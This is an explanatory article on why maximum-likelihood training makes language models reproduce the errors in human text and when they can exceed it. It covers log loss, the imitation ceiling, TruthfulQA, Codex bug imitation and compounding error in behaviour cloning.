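# Why maximum-likelihood training reproduces human data, errors included, and how a model can still exceed it

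## What a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Developers fit it to an enormous body of human writing, most of it from the web, by adjusting the numbers inside the network to make that writing as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood training. It uses no information about whether the writing is true or good. The imitation ceiling is the claim that a model trained to imitate human data can do no better than that data. Whether the claim holds depends on exactly what the training optimises and on how people generate text from the trained model.

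### Tokens and the probability of a text

Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, tokens and words mostly coincide. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. They illustrate prediction with the context "So long and thanks for". The context is all the text before the token to be predicted, including any prompt a user typed. With the vocabulary simplified to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. For each context, the model outputs only a list of probabilities like this one.

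The chain rule of probability turns such lists into a probability for a whole text. Take the probability of the first token, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and carry on to the end:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_H)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}P(w_h\mid w_1,\dots,w_{h-1})$$

Here H is the number of tokens, also called the horizon. In the lecture slides *N-gram Language Models* (2026), the probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

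The rule is exact, and it lets a model give a probability to sentences that nobody has written. Nearly all possible sentences are unwritten. By the slides' count, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows around 10<sup>47</sup> ten-word sentences, and no corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of them. So the model's probabilities for an unfamiliar context have to come from what the network learned from similar ones.

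### Log loss and what it is made of

Training measures how bad a prediction was by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word was "all", the model above has a log loss of 0.82 (in natural logarithms; another base only changes the unit). If it was "that", the loss is 2.53. The loss is zero when the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

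In the training loop Jurafsky and Martin describe, the network receives the true preceding tokens at each position in a text, even where it would have predicted different ones, and outputs its probabilities for the next token. The training program averages the log losses over many positions, adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats the process with more text.

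Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses at the separate positions add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole text: 0.82 for "all" plus 0.26 for "the" makes 1.08, which is the negative logarithm of 0.34. Lowering the total log loss on a corpus is therefore the same thing as raising the probability of that corpus. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write the goal for n training texts as

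$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log q\left(w_h^i\mid w_1^i,\dots,w_{h-1}^i\right)$$

where q ranges over all the models that the network's weights can express. It is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation, the same method a statistician would use to fit a curve.

A finite corpus is a sample from something larger. The data distribution, written p, is the probability of each possible text under the process that produced the training data. Averaged over p, the log loss of a model q is the cross-entropy of p and q:

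$$H(p,q)=-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

Replacing q with p itself gives the entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which measures how unpredictable the data are even to somebody who knows every probability exactly. The remaining quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$. Writing log q in the cross-entropy as log p minus log(p/q), and splitting the sum, gives the identity on which everything later rests:

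$$\text{expected log loss}=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The second, the divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those of the data. Training therefore lowers the loss only by shrinking the divergence.

Suppose that when texts in the corpus ask for the capital of Australia, the answer that follows is Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney, which is wrong, 30% of the time. The entropy of that answer is 0.611 nats. Three models would compare as follows.

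| Model's probability for Canberra | Entropy of the data | KL divergence | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

The model in the last row names the right city more often than the other two, and it has the worst loss.

KL divergence is also lopsided, because it weights each discrepancy by how often the text involved appears in the data. If a model is perfect except that it puts 1% of its probability on gibberish no person would write, the divergence is about 0.01. If it is perfect except that it gives a one-in-a-million chance to a continuation people write 1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.08, and it would be infinite if that chance were exactly zero. Leaving out something people write raises the divergence much more than adding a little that they don't, so a model trained to minimize it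 will tend to cover rare and odd text as well as the usual.

### Scoring a text and generating one

Everything so far concerns scoring, in which the model computes the probability of an existing text without any randomness. To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer context, repeating until it draws a special end token. Scoring and sampling use the same lists of probabilities, so by the chain rule the chance of drawing a particular text equals the probability the model gives it when scoring.

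Scoring and sampling differ in where the context comes from. In scoring, and so in training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. In sampling, the context fills up with the model's own output, so if an early token is strange, all later predictions depend partly on it. A low log loss is therefore direct evidence about the model in contexts that people produce, but only indirect evidence about it in contexts that sampling produces.

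The two uses can also give different answers to the same question. The middle model in the table gives Canberra a higher probability than Sydney, so comparing the two probabilities always gives the right answer, while sampling gives Sydney three times in ten. Jurafsky and Martin explain that people seldom use plain sampling in practice, because a vocabulary contains many improbable tokens, which together come up often enough to make weird sentences. The most common remedy is a setting called temperature, which can shift probability towards the likelier tokens. "Sampling" without further qualification means drawing from the model's unaltered probabilities, at temperature 1.

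### Behaviour cloning, and the missing reward

Roboticists were training machines by imitation long before large language models existed. In behaviour cloning, they record what a demonstrator saw and did, then fit a model to predict the action from the situation, as they would fit any other predictor. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists many applications, starting with a self-driving vehicle from 1988.

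Next-token prediction is a case of imitation learning. Rohatgi and colleagues treat the context with all the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action, whose only effect is to lengthen the context by that token. Under log loss, the two training objectives are then the same formula. Text is a simpler setting than driving, where the next situation depends on the road and other people's cars as well as on the steering. Theorems about imitation, in particular about what happens to small errors over many steps, therefore apply directly to language models.

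Imitation-learning data record what a person chose but not how strongly the person favored that choice. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), gives the example of a driver at a crossroads. The data show the choice, "turn right", but not whether the driver was 80% inclined to turn right or entirely sure. A corpus likewise contains the word somebody wrote and none of the alternatives, so a model can recover proportions like the 70 and 30 above only by pooling many texts.

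Log loss also leaves out reward, and this is the omission that matters for the imitation ceiling. A reward is a score for how good an output is, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a point for a won game, or the share of tests that a piece of code passes. People care about an imitator's average reward. In Foster and colleagues' definition of the problem, the learner sees demonstrations but no rewards, and aims to do nearly as well as the demonstrator on a reward that stays hidden. They allow the demonstrator to follow any policy, including a poor one. With a reward of 1 for Canberra, the three models in the table earn 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on average, and the model that earns 0.9 has the worst log loss.

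Many in the field accept that imitation learning is limited by the quality of its demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call it a common confusion to expect more, since the method is meant to replicate the expert's behaviour. However, they also list work that outperforms a flawed demonstrator by adding something to imitation.

### A corpus has many authors

The web has many demonstrators rather than one. Openly documented language models train mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each containing billions of pages. They also train on more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers filter out duplicates, boilerplate, adult content and toxic text. None of those filters checks whether a page is correct. The remaining text comes disproportionately from the United States and other rich countries, and its writers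 range from specialists to people repeating something they half remember.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the simplest mathematical picture of such a corpus. There are k authors, an author being any source of training data, and author i has a personal distribution $f_i(y\mid x)$ over outputs y in context x. Each training example comes from one author, picked at random with equal chances, so the data distribution is the plain average

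$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x)$$

If seven of ten authors always write Canberra and three always write Sydney, together they produce the 70–30 split of the earlier example, even though no individual author's answers are split. Ten authors who each write Canberra seven times in ten would produce the same split, and a model fitted to these answers alone would be the same in both cases. The model retains the proportions, but it retains information about who wrote what only to the extent that the context helps identify the author.

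In real corpora, prolific authors supply more of the text and people choose what to write about, so the weights in the formula are unequal and vary with context. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification and that some of their conclusions could change without it.

The researchers test this idea on chess, where reward is easy to measure. They use human games from the public server Lichess, which number about a billion before any selection, and treat each player as an author with a known skill rating. A network of 50 million parameters learns to predict the written record of a game character by character. It isn't given the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Each record ends with the game's result, which is only a few more characters for the model to predict. The researchers train the model on games from players below a chosen rating, then rate its play to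 check whether it achieves a higher reward than the best of those players, which they call transcendence.

### What comes after imitation

Jurafsky and Martin count four stages in the training of today's assistants. The first, called pretraining, is next-token prediction on a huge corpus. It produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, one early base model replied with another request of the same form, about the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable guess at what comes next if the text is a list of exercises.

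The second stage, instruction tuning, uses the same log loss on a smaller corpus of instructions and good responses, so the model is still imitating people, though a more select group of authors. The later two stages add a reward. Preference alignment makes the responses that human or automated judges favoured more probable, and reinforcement learning does the same for answers that a program can verify. A finished assistant's exam score therefore reflects both imitation and reward, and cannot by itself show whether training only on human text puts a ceiling on the quality of a model's outputs. Settling that requires theorems about the log loss or experiments on models that had no other training.

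## Why the best possible fit repeats the errors in human text

A model with the lowest possible log loss on human text gives wrong answers exactly as often as the text does. The proof is short and holds for any subject and any way of scoring answers, but it depends on six premises, and most uses of a real language model violate at least one of them.

### From the loss to the average author

Take a single question. Suppose that a share $a$ of the texts containing it continue with the right answer, and the rest continue with the same wrong one. A model that gives the right answer probability $q$ has an expected log loss of

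$$L(q)=-a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-a/q+(1-a)/(1-q)$, is zero only where $q=a$. A model lowers its loss by moving $q$, the probability it gives the right answer, toward $a$, even when $q$ is above $a$ and has to fall.

In the example of Australia's capital, 70% of the texts have Canberra and 30% have Sydney. Compared with a model that matches the data, a model that gives Canberra 90% has a lower loss on the Canberra texts (0.105 instead of 0.357) but a higher loss on the Sydney texts (2.303 instead of 1.204). Weighted by how common each kind of text is, the decrease is 0.176 and the increase is 0.330, so its average loss is higher. Further training on the same data would therefore lower its accuracy from 90% to 70%.

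The same holds for any number of possible answers, because the KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal those of the data. The best possible fit is therefore the data distribution itself in every context the data cover. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a learner that can choose any function, so neither a shortage of text nor a small network can explain the ceiling they derive.

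When the data come from several authors in equal shares, the best fit is the average of the authors' distributions. Sampling from it is equivalent to picking an author at random and letting that author answer, which is different from averaging the answers. Suppose three people estimate a distance of 100 kilometres as 85, 95 and 120. The mean of their estimates is exactly right, but a model that fits them perfectly outputs 85, 95 or 120, each a third of the time, and never 100.

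The last step brings in reward. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for output $y$ in context $x$, and let $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ be how often context $x$ comes up when somebody evaluates the model. Then the average reward of any distribution $f$ over outputs is

$$R(f)=\sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\sum_y f(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

Each probability enters this sum multiplied by a fixed number, so the reward is linear in the distribution, and the reward of a mixture is the mixture of the rewards. For the best fit $\hat f$ to the text of $k$ authors, that means

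$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

The inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Zhang and colleagues state this result as Proposition 1, which rules out transcendence in their setting, whoever wrote the training text and whatever the test.

Suppose three authors write equal amounts of text and answer correctly 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. A model that fits their text perfectly is right 60% of the time, which is twice the weakest author's accuracy but 30 points below the best author's. It could match the best author only if all three were equally accurate. The model would still fall short if the authors wrote different amounts. For example, if the weakest wrote half of the text and the others a quarter each, it would be right 52.5% of the time.

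The proof holds whatever the reward measures, whether truth, elegance or profit. It also holds if the test contains the questions in different proportions from the training text. The result is an equality, so the perfect imitator scores no higher and no lower than the average author.

### Average author, best author, any human

The claim that imitation has a ceiling may mean that a model cannot beat the average author of its data, that it cannot beat the best author, or that it cannot do anything that no human could do. In the example, the average author is right 60% of the time and the best author 90%. The proof gives no figure for what humans could do. Someone who never wrote about the question might always get it right, and so might the best author with another hour to think.

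Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, makes similar distinctions for questions with numerical answers, measuring error as squared distance from the truth. A computer is superhuman in the weak sense if its error is no larger than the average error of individual people. For the medium sense, the limit is the error of the people's averaged answer; for the strong sense, that of the best person overall; and for the super-strong sense, that of whoever is best on each question.

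For the three estimates of the 100-kilometre distance, the average squared error of an individual is about 217, the best individual's is 25, and the averaged answer's is zero. A perfect imitator that samples its answers has an expected squared error of about 217, so it exactly meets the weak standard and fails the others. The averaged answer does not always beat the best individual. If the estimates had been 100, 130 and 130, one person would have been exactly right and the average would have been off by 20.

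Evidence that a model can beat the average author of its training data does not show that it can beat the best author, or the best human, although a model that cannot beat the average author cannot beat the best one either. A chess model trained on beginners' games may play better than all of those beginners and still lose to any strong club player. Much confusion comes from treating such a result as a refutation of the claim that a model cannot exceed the best human, or from citing Proposition 1, which concerns the people who wrote the data, as proof of that claim.

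### The six premises

1. The fit is exact. A real network has finite data and finite size, so its probabilities differ somewhat from those of the text, and some of its errors are ones no author made.
2. The program samples at temperature 1. At other temperatures the outputs come from a different distribution, and the averaging step no longer applies to them. A program that always takes the most probable answer would answer Canberra every time.
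3. Authorship does not depend on the context. Some authors may write more than others, but each must have the same share of the text in every context. If lawyers write most of what there is about law, the average tilts towards them on legal questions, and a perfect imitator's score over all subjects can exceed that of any single author. Zhang and colleagues note that transcendence may become possible once the shares vary in this way.
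4. The program draws one output and uses it. If somebody draws ten and keeps one that passes a test, the reward of a single draw no longer describes the result.
5. The human in the comparison has the information that the author had. A reporter who writes down yesterday's rainfall has read the gauge. The proof limits the model to the reporter's accuracy, which may be perfect. It sets no limit relative to a person who has to guess the rainfall from the same preceding text.
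6. The test contexts lie within the support of the data distribution. Where the training process would never produce a context, the log loss there is never part of the average, and the fit leaves the model's output in that context undetermined. A context may be missing from the corpus and still lie within the support, as nearly every long prompt is.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, state two of these explicitly as assumptions: that all authors write about the same mix of contexts, and that the test stays within the support. Their notation also shows how much of the argument survives when authorship does vary. Write $g(i\mid x)$ for the probability that a text with context $x$ comes from author $i$, and $r_x(f)$ for the expected reward in that context. Then

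$$r_x(\hat f)=\sum_i g(i\mid x)\,r_x(f_i)\le\max_i r_x(f_i)$$

The weight on each author now varies by context, so the model's overall average reward may be higher than any individual author's. Within each context, its reward is still an average over the people who wrote there, so it cannot exceed that of the best of them. A perfect imitator of specialists could therefore be superhuman in Cunningham's strong sense, but it could not outperform the best author on any one question unless some further premise failed.

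### A test with known error rates

Checking the equality in Proposition 1 directly requires knowing how often each author is wrong. This is hard to find out for text on the web, so Abreu and colleagues simulated the authors. They took the structure of a large graph of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the people and places with invented names so that no language model could already have been trained on the facts. They gave each simulated author its own copy of the graph, in which a set share of the facts was correct. In each incorrect fact, they had replaced one of the two names with another of the same type, such as one country with another.

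The simulated authors then wrote paragraphs about entities in the graph, using simple sentence templates. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on ten million of these paragraphs and had it complete each true fact. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the share of facts that each author knew, as the theorem predicts. The experiment was designed to meet the theorem's premises. The authors' errors were independent, none of them specialised in this version, and the training text covered every test fact. The result therefore confirms that a trained network can come close to the ideal case, but it doesn't show whether the web resembles that case.

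### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test on real human text, distinguishes two unrelated reasons a language model can be wrong. The first is a poor fit to the training text. For example, when asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643. That mistake is uncommon on web pages, and a better fit to the arithmetic in the training text would remove it. The second reason is that the wrong answer has a high probability in the training text, so a better fit makes the model more likely to give it. The paper calls this second kind of wrong answer an imitative falsehood.

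TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that the researchers expected some people to answer incorrectly, in 38 categories including health, law and superstition. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. To select 437 of the questions, the researchers tested candidates on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 using what they had learned from that testing, but did not filter them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed.

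The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 21%. A person who answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. The model gave informative but false answers 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person.

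Larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When the researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest version's answer was seven years of bad luck. Larger models of that period did better on most other language tasks. The decline in truthfulness would be expected if larger models were fitting human text more closely and people often write down the superstition.

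Some of the decline might occur because small models often give empty answers, which these scoring rules count as truthful. Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which models could not give empty answers. They compared the probability a model gave to the true reference answers with the probability it gave to the false ones. The larger models again did worse than the smaller ones, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

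The wording of the questions does not seem to be responsible either. The researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these control questions. Paraphrasing the original questions changed the scores little. The researchers concede that a subtler weakness, related to meaning rather than form, is harder to rule out.

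The test supports a narrower claim than the theorem. Nobody counted how often each false answer occurs in the training text, so the results cannot show that models are wrong as often as people are. The 58% comes from questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-3, and the model was compared with one diligent person using a search engine, who is much better informed than the average author of a web page. The researchers also generated the answers by greedy decoding, which produces a false answer only if the model makes it the most probable continuation. The multiple-choice version uses the model's unaltered probabilities, so it is nearer to the conditions of the proof.

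### Bugs that follow bugs

Code makes a cleaner test, because running it shows whether it works. OpenAI built its Codex models by training language models further on public code from GitHub, still by next-token prediction. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a model that continues text the way its training data does should follow poor code with more poor code, even when it could do better.

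One experiment with Codex used 30 short programming problems, each paired with a solution containing a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count or a single mistyped character. Code like this usually runs without an error message but gives a wrong result. Codex then tried to solve 158 problems under three conditions: after seeing three other problems with correct solutions, after seeing three with buggy solutions, and without any examples.

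Codex wrote working code less often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling (2023)* points out that the larger models still produced more correct code than the smaller ones after both kinds of example, but classes the widening gap as unwanted imitation. Bugs tend to follow bugs on GitHub, so a model predicts that code more accurately by predicting more bugs after buggy code.

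The strange prompts may simply have confused the model. Chen and colleagues doubt it, because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had chosen common bugs. But they did not measure how often a bug follows three buggy functions on GitHub, and they sampled at temperature 0.2. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect that imitation predicts but does not test its size. It also shows that a premise of the proof can fail, because the same model wrote better code when the context looked like the work of better programmers.

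In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied real mistakes instead of planted ones. They used bugs confined to a single statement, which software researchers call simple, stupid bugs, and compared how often Codex and similar models produced the known human mistake with how often they produced the known correct code. The models avoided some of the mistakes, but they reproduced the exact bug up to twice as often as the exact correct code. This doesn't show that the models make more mistakes than people, or measure their error rate in ordinary code, because the study only tested places where a programmer is known to have gone wrong. The training data may also have contained some of the bugs word for word.

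Imitation doesn't explain every failure on buggy code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs (2023)* describes a test in which models have to finish half-written functions that contain a bug. On one benchmark, four models completed 41.1% to 54.9% of the functions correctly from clean beginnings, but only 0.5% to 3.1% from buggy ones. Imitation alone could explain such a large drop only if programmers who write such a line almost never end up with a working function.

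The paper offers other explanations. The models may have been insensitive to the small change, since the common completions often stayed the same as for the clean beginning. Or they may have reacted to the bug without finding a way around it, because good code contains few examples of working around a bug. Either would be a weakness of the model, and a better fit might fix the first.

### Arguments for a ceiling, and a reply

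Well before chatbots, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning from games against itself, with no human games. When DeepMind (2017) announced the program, it added that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

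The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. The better imitator ended up the weaker player, as we would expect from the 70% and 90% models for Canberra. However, the comparison doesn't show how well a network can play by imitation alone, because both networks used a program that searched possible continuations of the game. The paper also compares the human-trained player with AlphaGo Zero, not with the people whose games it learned from.

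Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but say that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They give two reasons. First, developers have used up most of the human text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Second, new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people currently understand, so existing human data cannot contain them.

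Silver and Sutton illustrate this with history. A system trained to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained on those of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and running experiments. Silver and Sutton write that a system without such contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

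Proposition 1 gives little support to this claim about what any human could do. It implies that the model of 5,000 years ago would match the average author of the time, but only on questions those authors wrote about, and only with plain sampling. Both conditions may fail for a new theorem. We need experiments to find out whether a model can combine what its authors recorded into something none of them knew. The history in the essay does not settle this, because people also started from the beliefs of their day.

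Silver and Sutton use the phrase "impenetrable ceiling" to describe a limit of reinforcement learning in which a person judges each output without seeing its consequences, not a limit of imitation. A system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. The limit comes from the reward, so it would apply even to a model trained on text with no errors.

Cunningham responds to the idea of a ceiling with a small mathematical model, in which people learn about the world from questions they have seen answered, and a computer learns only to predict what the people say. If one person writes down everything she has observed, and the computer generalises as she does, it answers every question exactly as she would. He finds five ways for the computer to do better: it can average away the noise in people's answers, answer each question like the specialists who usually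 write about it, combine facts that different people know, generalise better than people do from the same observations, and use knowledge that informs people's judgments but that they cannot put into words. It can average away noise because it gives a single best estimate instead of a random sample, so it does not meet the conditions of Proposition 1. The computer does worse than the people if they record only part of what they have seen, or if they write at length about things they know little about. Cunningham expects imitation to reach his weak, medium and strong standards fairly easily, by reducing noise and pooling expertise. He called the evidence on the super-strong standard unclear, partly because many benchmarks treat human answers as the truth, and in 2023 he had not come up with a crisp question that a language model can answer accurately and no human can.

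## How small errors compound when the fit is imperfect

A real network never fits the data exactly. On a one-word answer, a small misfit changes the average reward only a little. In a long text it can do more damage, because the model continues from its own output. One bad token can produce a context that no person would have written, and the model has had little training on such contexts.

### The quadratic bound

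*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon.

The argument is short if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let an episode have H steps, each worth at most one point. In the situations the demonstrator gets into, the model chooses a different action at step h with probability $e_h$, and the average of these probabilities over the episode is e. Until its first error, the model has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in one of the demonstrator's situations. The chance that the first error comes at step h is therefore at most $e_h$. In the worst case the model earns nothing from then on, which costs it H − h + 1 points. Adding up over the steps gives

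$$\text{expected loss}\le\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h\,(H-h+1)\le H\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_h=eH^2$$

With an error rate of e = 0.01 per step and an episode of H = 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 100 points. That is every point in the episode, so the bound guarantees nothing. If errors are independent and the model earns nothing from its first error onward, it keeps 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 63 points on average and loses about 37. If it can repair each error by the next step, it loses one point per error, or about 1 in total.

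The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. With e = 0.0001 and fatal errors, the expected loss is about 0.5 points over 100 steps and about 48 over 1,000, so an episode ten times as long loses nearly a hundred times as much. If the errors were repaired, the loss would grow only tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

No proof can remove the square, because on some problems the loss does grow that fast. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous one. The formula given there for the expected number of mistakes matches a yes-or-no sequence in which one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip sets it right. At e = 0.01 and H = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, while counting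 only the slips would give 1.

### Recoverability and DAgger

The harm from one error depends on the task. A driver can recover from drifting towards the edge of the lane but not from going over a cliff. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and prove that the loss is at most uHe. They do this by having the model act for the first t steps and the demonstrator for the rest, then comparing t with t + 1. Giving the model one more step adds at most u, and only if the model errs at that step, so H such changes add at most uHe.

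If the demonstrator can recover from an error within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to H. If recovery is impossible, u can be as large as H, and the loss can again grow in proportion to H².

However, the e in this bound is the error rate in the situations the model gets into. Behaviour cloning does not control that rate, because all its data come from situations the demonstrator encountered. Even when a mistake is easy to recover from, the model may fail to recover because no demonstration showed how.

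Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained model then acts for itself, and the demonstrator labels each situation the model reaches with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The program adds these examples to the existing data, trains a new model on all of it, and repeats the process. If the loss function meets certain technical conditions, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the models has an error rate in the situations it reaches itself that is close to the lowest any available model could achieve on the pooled data. That model's total number of mistakes then grows in proportion to H. DAgger did better than the earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

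Because the demonstrator supplies every label, DAgger can bring a model closer to the demonstrator but doesn't train it to surpass them. DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can respond to the model's output, and pretraining on a fixed corpus doesn't provide one. A web page shows how its author continued their own text, but not how they would continue a model's unfinished paragraph that already contains small errors.

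*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that, without further queries, a learner that knows how each action changes the situation can reduce the dependence on the horizon H by a factor of at least √H. Text meets this condition because each action only appends a token. But the guarantee weakens as the number of possible situations grows, and text has far too many possible contexts for the guarantee to be useful.

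### Counting whole episodes instead of steps

For more than a decade the usual conclusion was that behaviour cloning suffers from the square and interactive methods such as DAgger escape it. Foster and colleagues showed that much of the difference came from the analysis. The older proofs take n demonstrations, derive an error rate per step, and multiply by the horizon to allow for the damage. Foster and colleagues never compute a rate per step. They use the fact that minimising log loss is maximum-likelihood estimation for whole episodes, and measure the misfit between whole episodes with the squared Hellinger distance

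$$D_H^2(p,q)=\sum_y\left(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. Suppose that one of the models the network can express is the demonstrator itself. If there are M such models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model q satisfies

$$D_H^2(p,q)\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon, H, does not appear. It could only matter through M, which would grow with H if the network had separate weights for each step. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, uses the same weights at every position.

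The remaining step is to relate this distance to reward. Suppose the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R. If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, then the model's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $4R\,D_H^2(p,q)$. The proof uses the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator anywhere in the episode. This chance is the same along the demonstrator's path as along the model's, because the paths are identical up to the first departure. The bound has no factor of H because a departure lowers the total reward by at most R, however many steps are left, and a demonstration on which the two would differ counts against the model as a whole.

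This is consistent with the example of e = 0.01 and H = 100, where the model has a 63% chance of departing at some point in the episode. The theorem implies that a well-trained network's chance of departing anywhere stays on the order of 1/n with n demonstrations, so its error rate per step, e, has to be lower for longer episodes.

The problem is harder when the demonstrator acts at random, and human text as a whole is that kind of demonstrator. Two samples from the same demonstrator will often disagree, so a disagreement no longer indicates an error. The model has to estimate probabilities, and the error in an estimated proportion shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. If 70% of texts have Canberra, an estimate of that share is typically off by 4.6 percentage points with 100 texts and by 0.46 with 10,000. The bounds behave the same way. In this table, C stands for ln(M/δ),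 and constants and minor logarithmic factors are omitted.

| Guaranteed loss after n demonstrations | Total reward at most R | Up to one point per step, so R = H |
|---|---|---|
| Older analysis, deterministic demonstrator | RHC/n | H²C/n |
| Log-loss analysis, deterministic demonstrator | RC/n | HC/n |
| Log-loss analysis, random demonstrator, worst case | R√(C/n) | H√(C/n) |

For a reward that comes once per text, such as whether a proof is valid, the middle column applies, and the result doesn't depend on the horizon H for either kind of demonstrator. When every step earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss at a fixed level is proportional to H for a deterministic demonstrator and to H² for a random one. The H² worst case occurs only when the demonstrator's random choices greatly affect the total reward. If no single choice can change the total by much in either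 direction, the number needed is again proportional to H.

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the demonstrator cannot improve on these rates in general, as long as the network uses the same weights at every step and can express the demonstrator. Querying can still help on particular tasks. In one example they construct, the demonstrator behaves in a very complicated way at the first step but has an easy correction at the second. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated first step.

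They tested the theory on four tasks, varying the horizon. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator was a network of the same architecture that started from random weights and learned only from demonstrations. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks to the right, the imitator's shortfall in reward was about the same for every horizon between 50 and 500. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. In a simple driving game, it grew a little.

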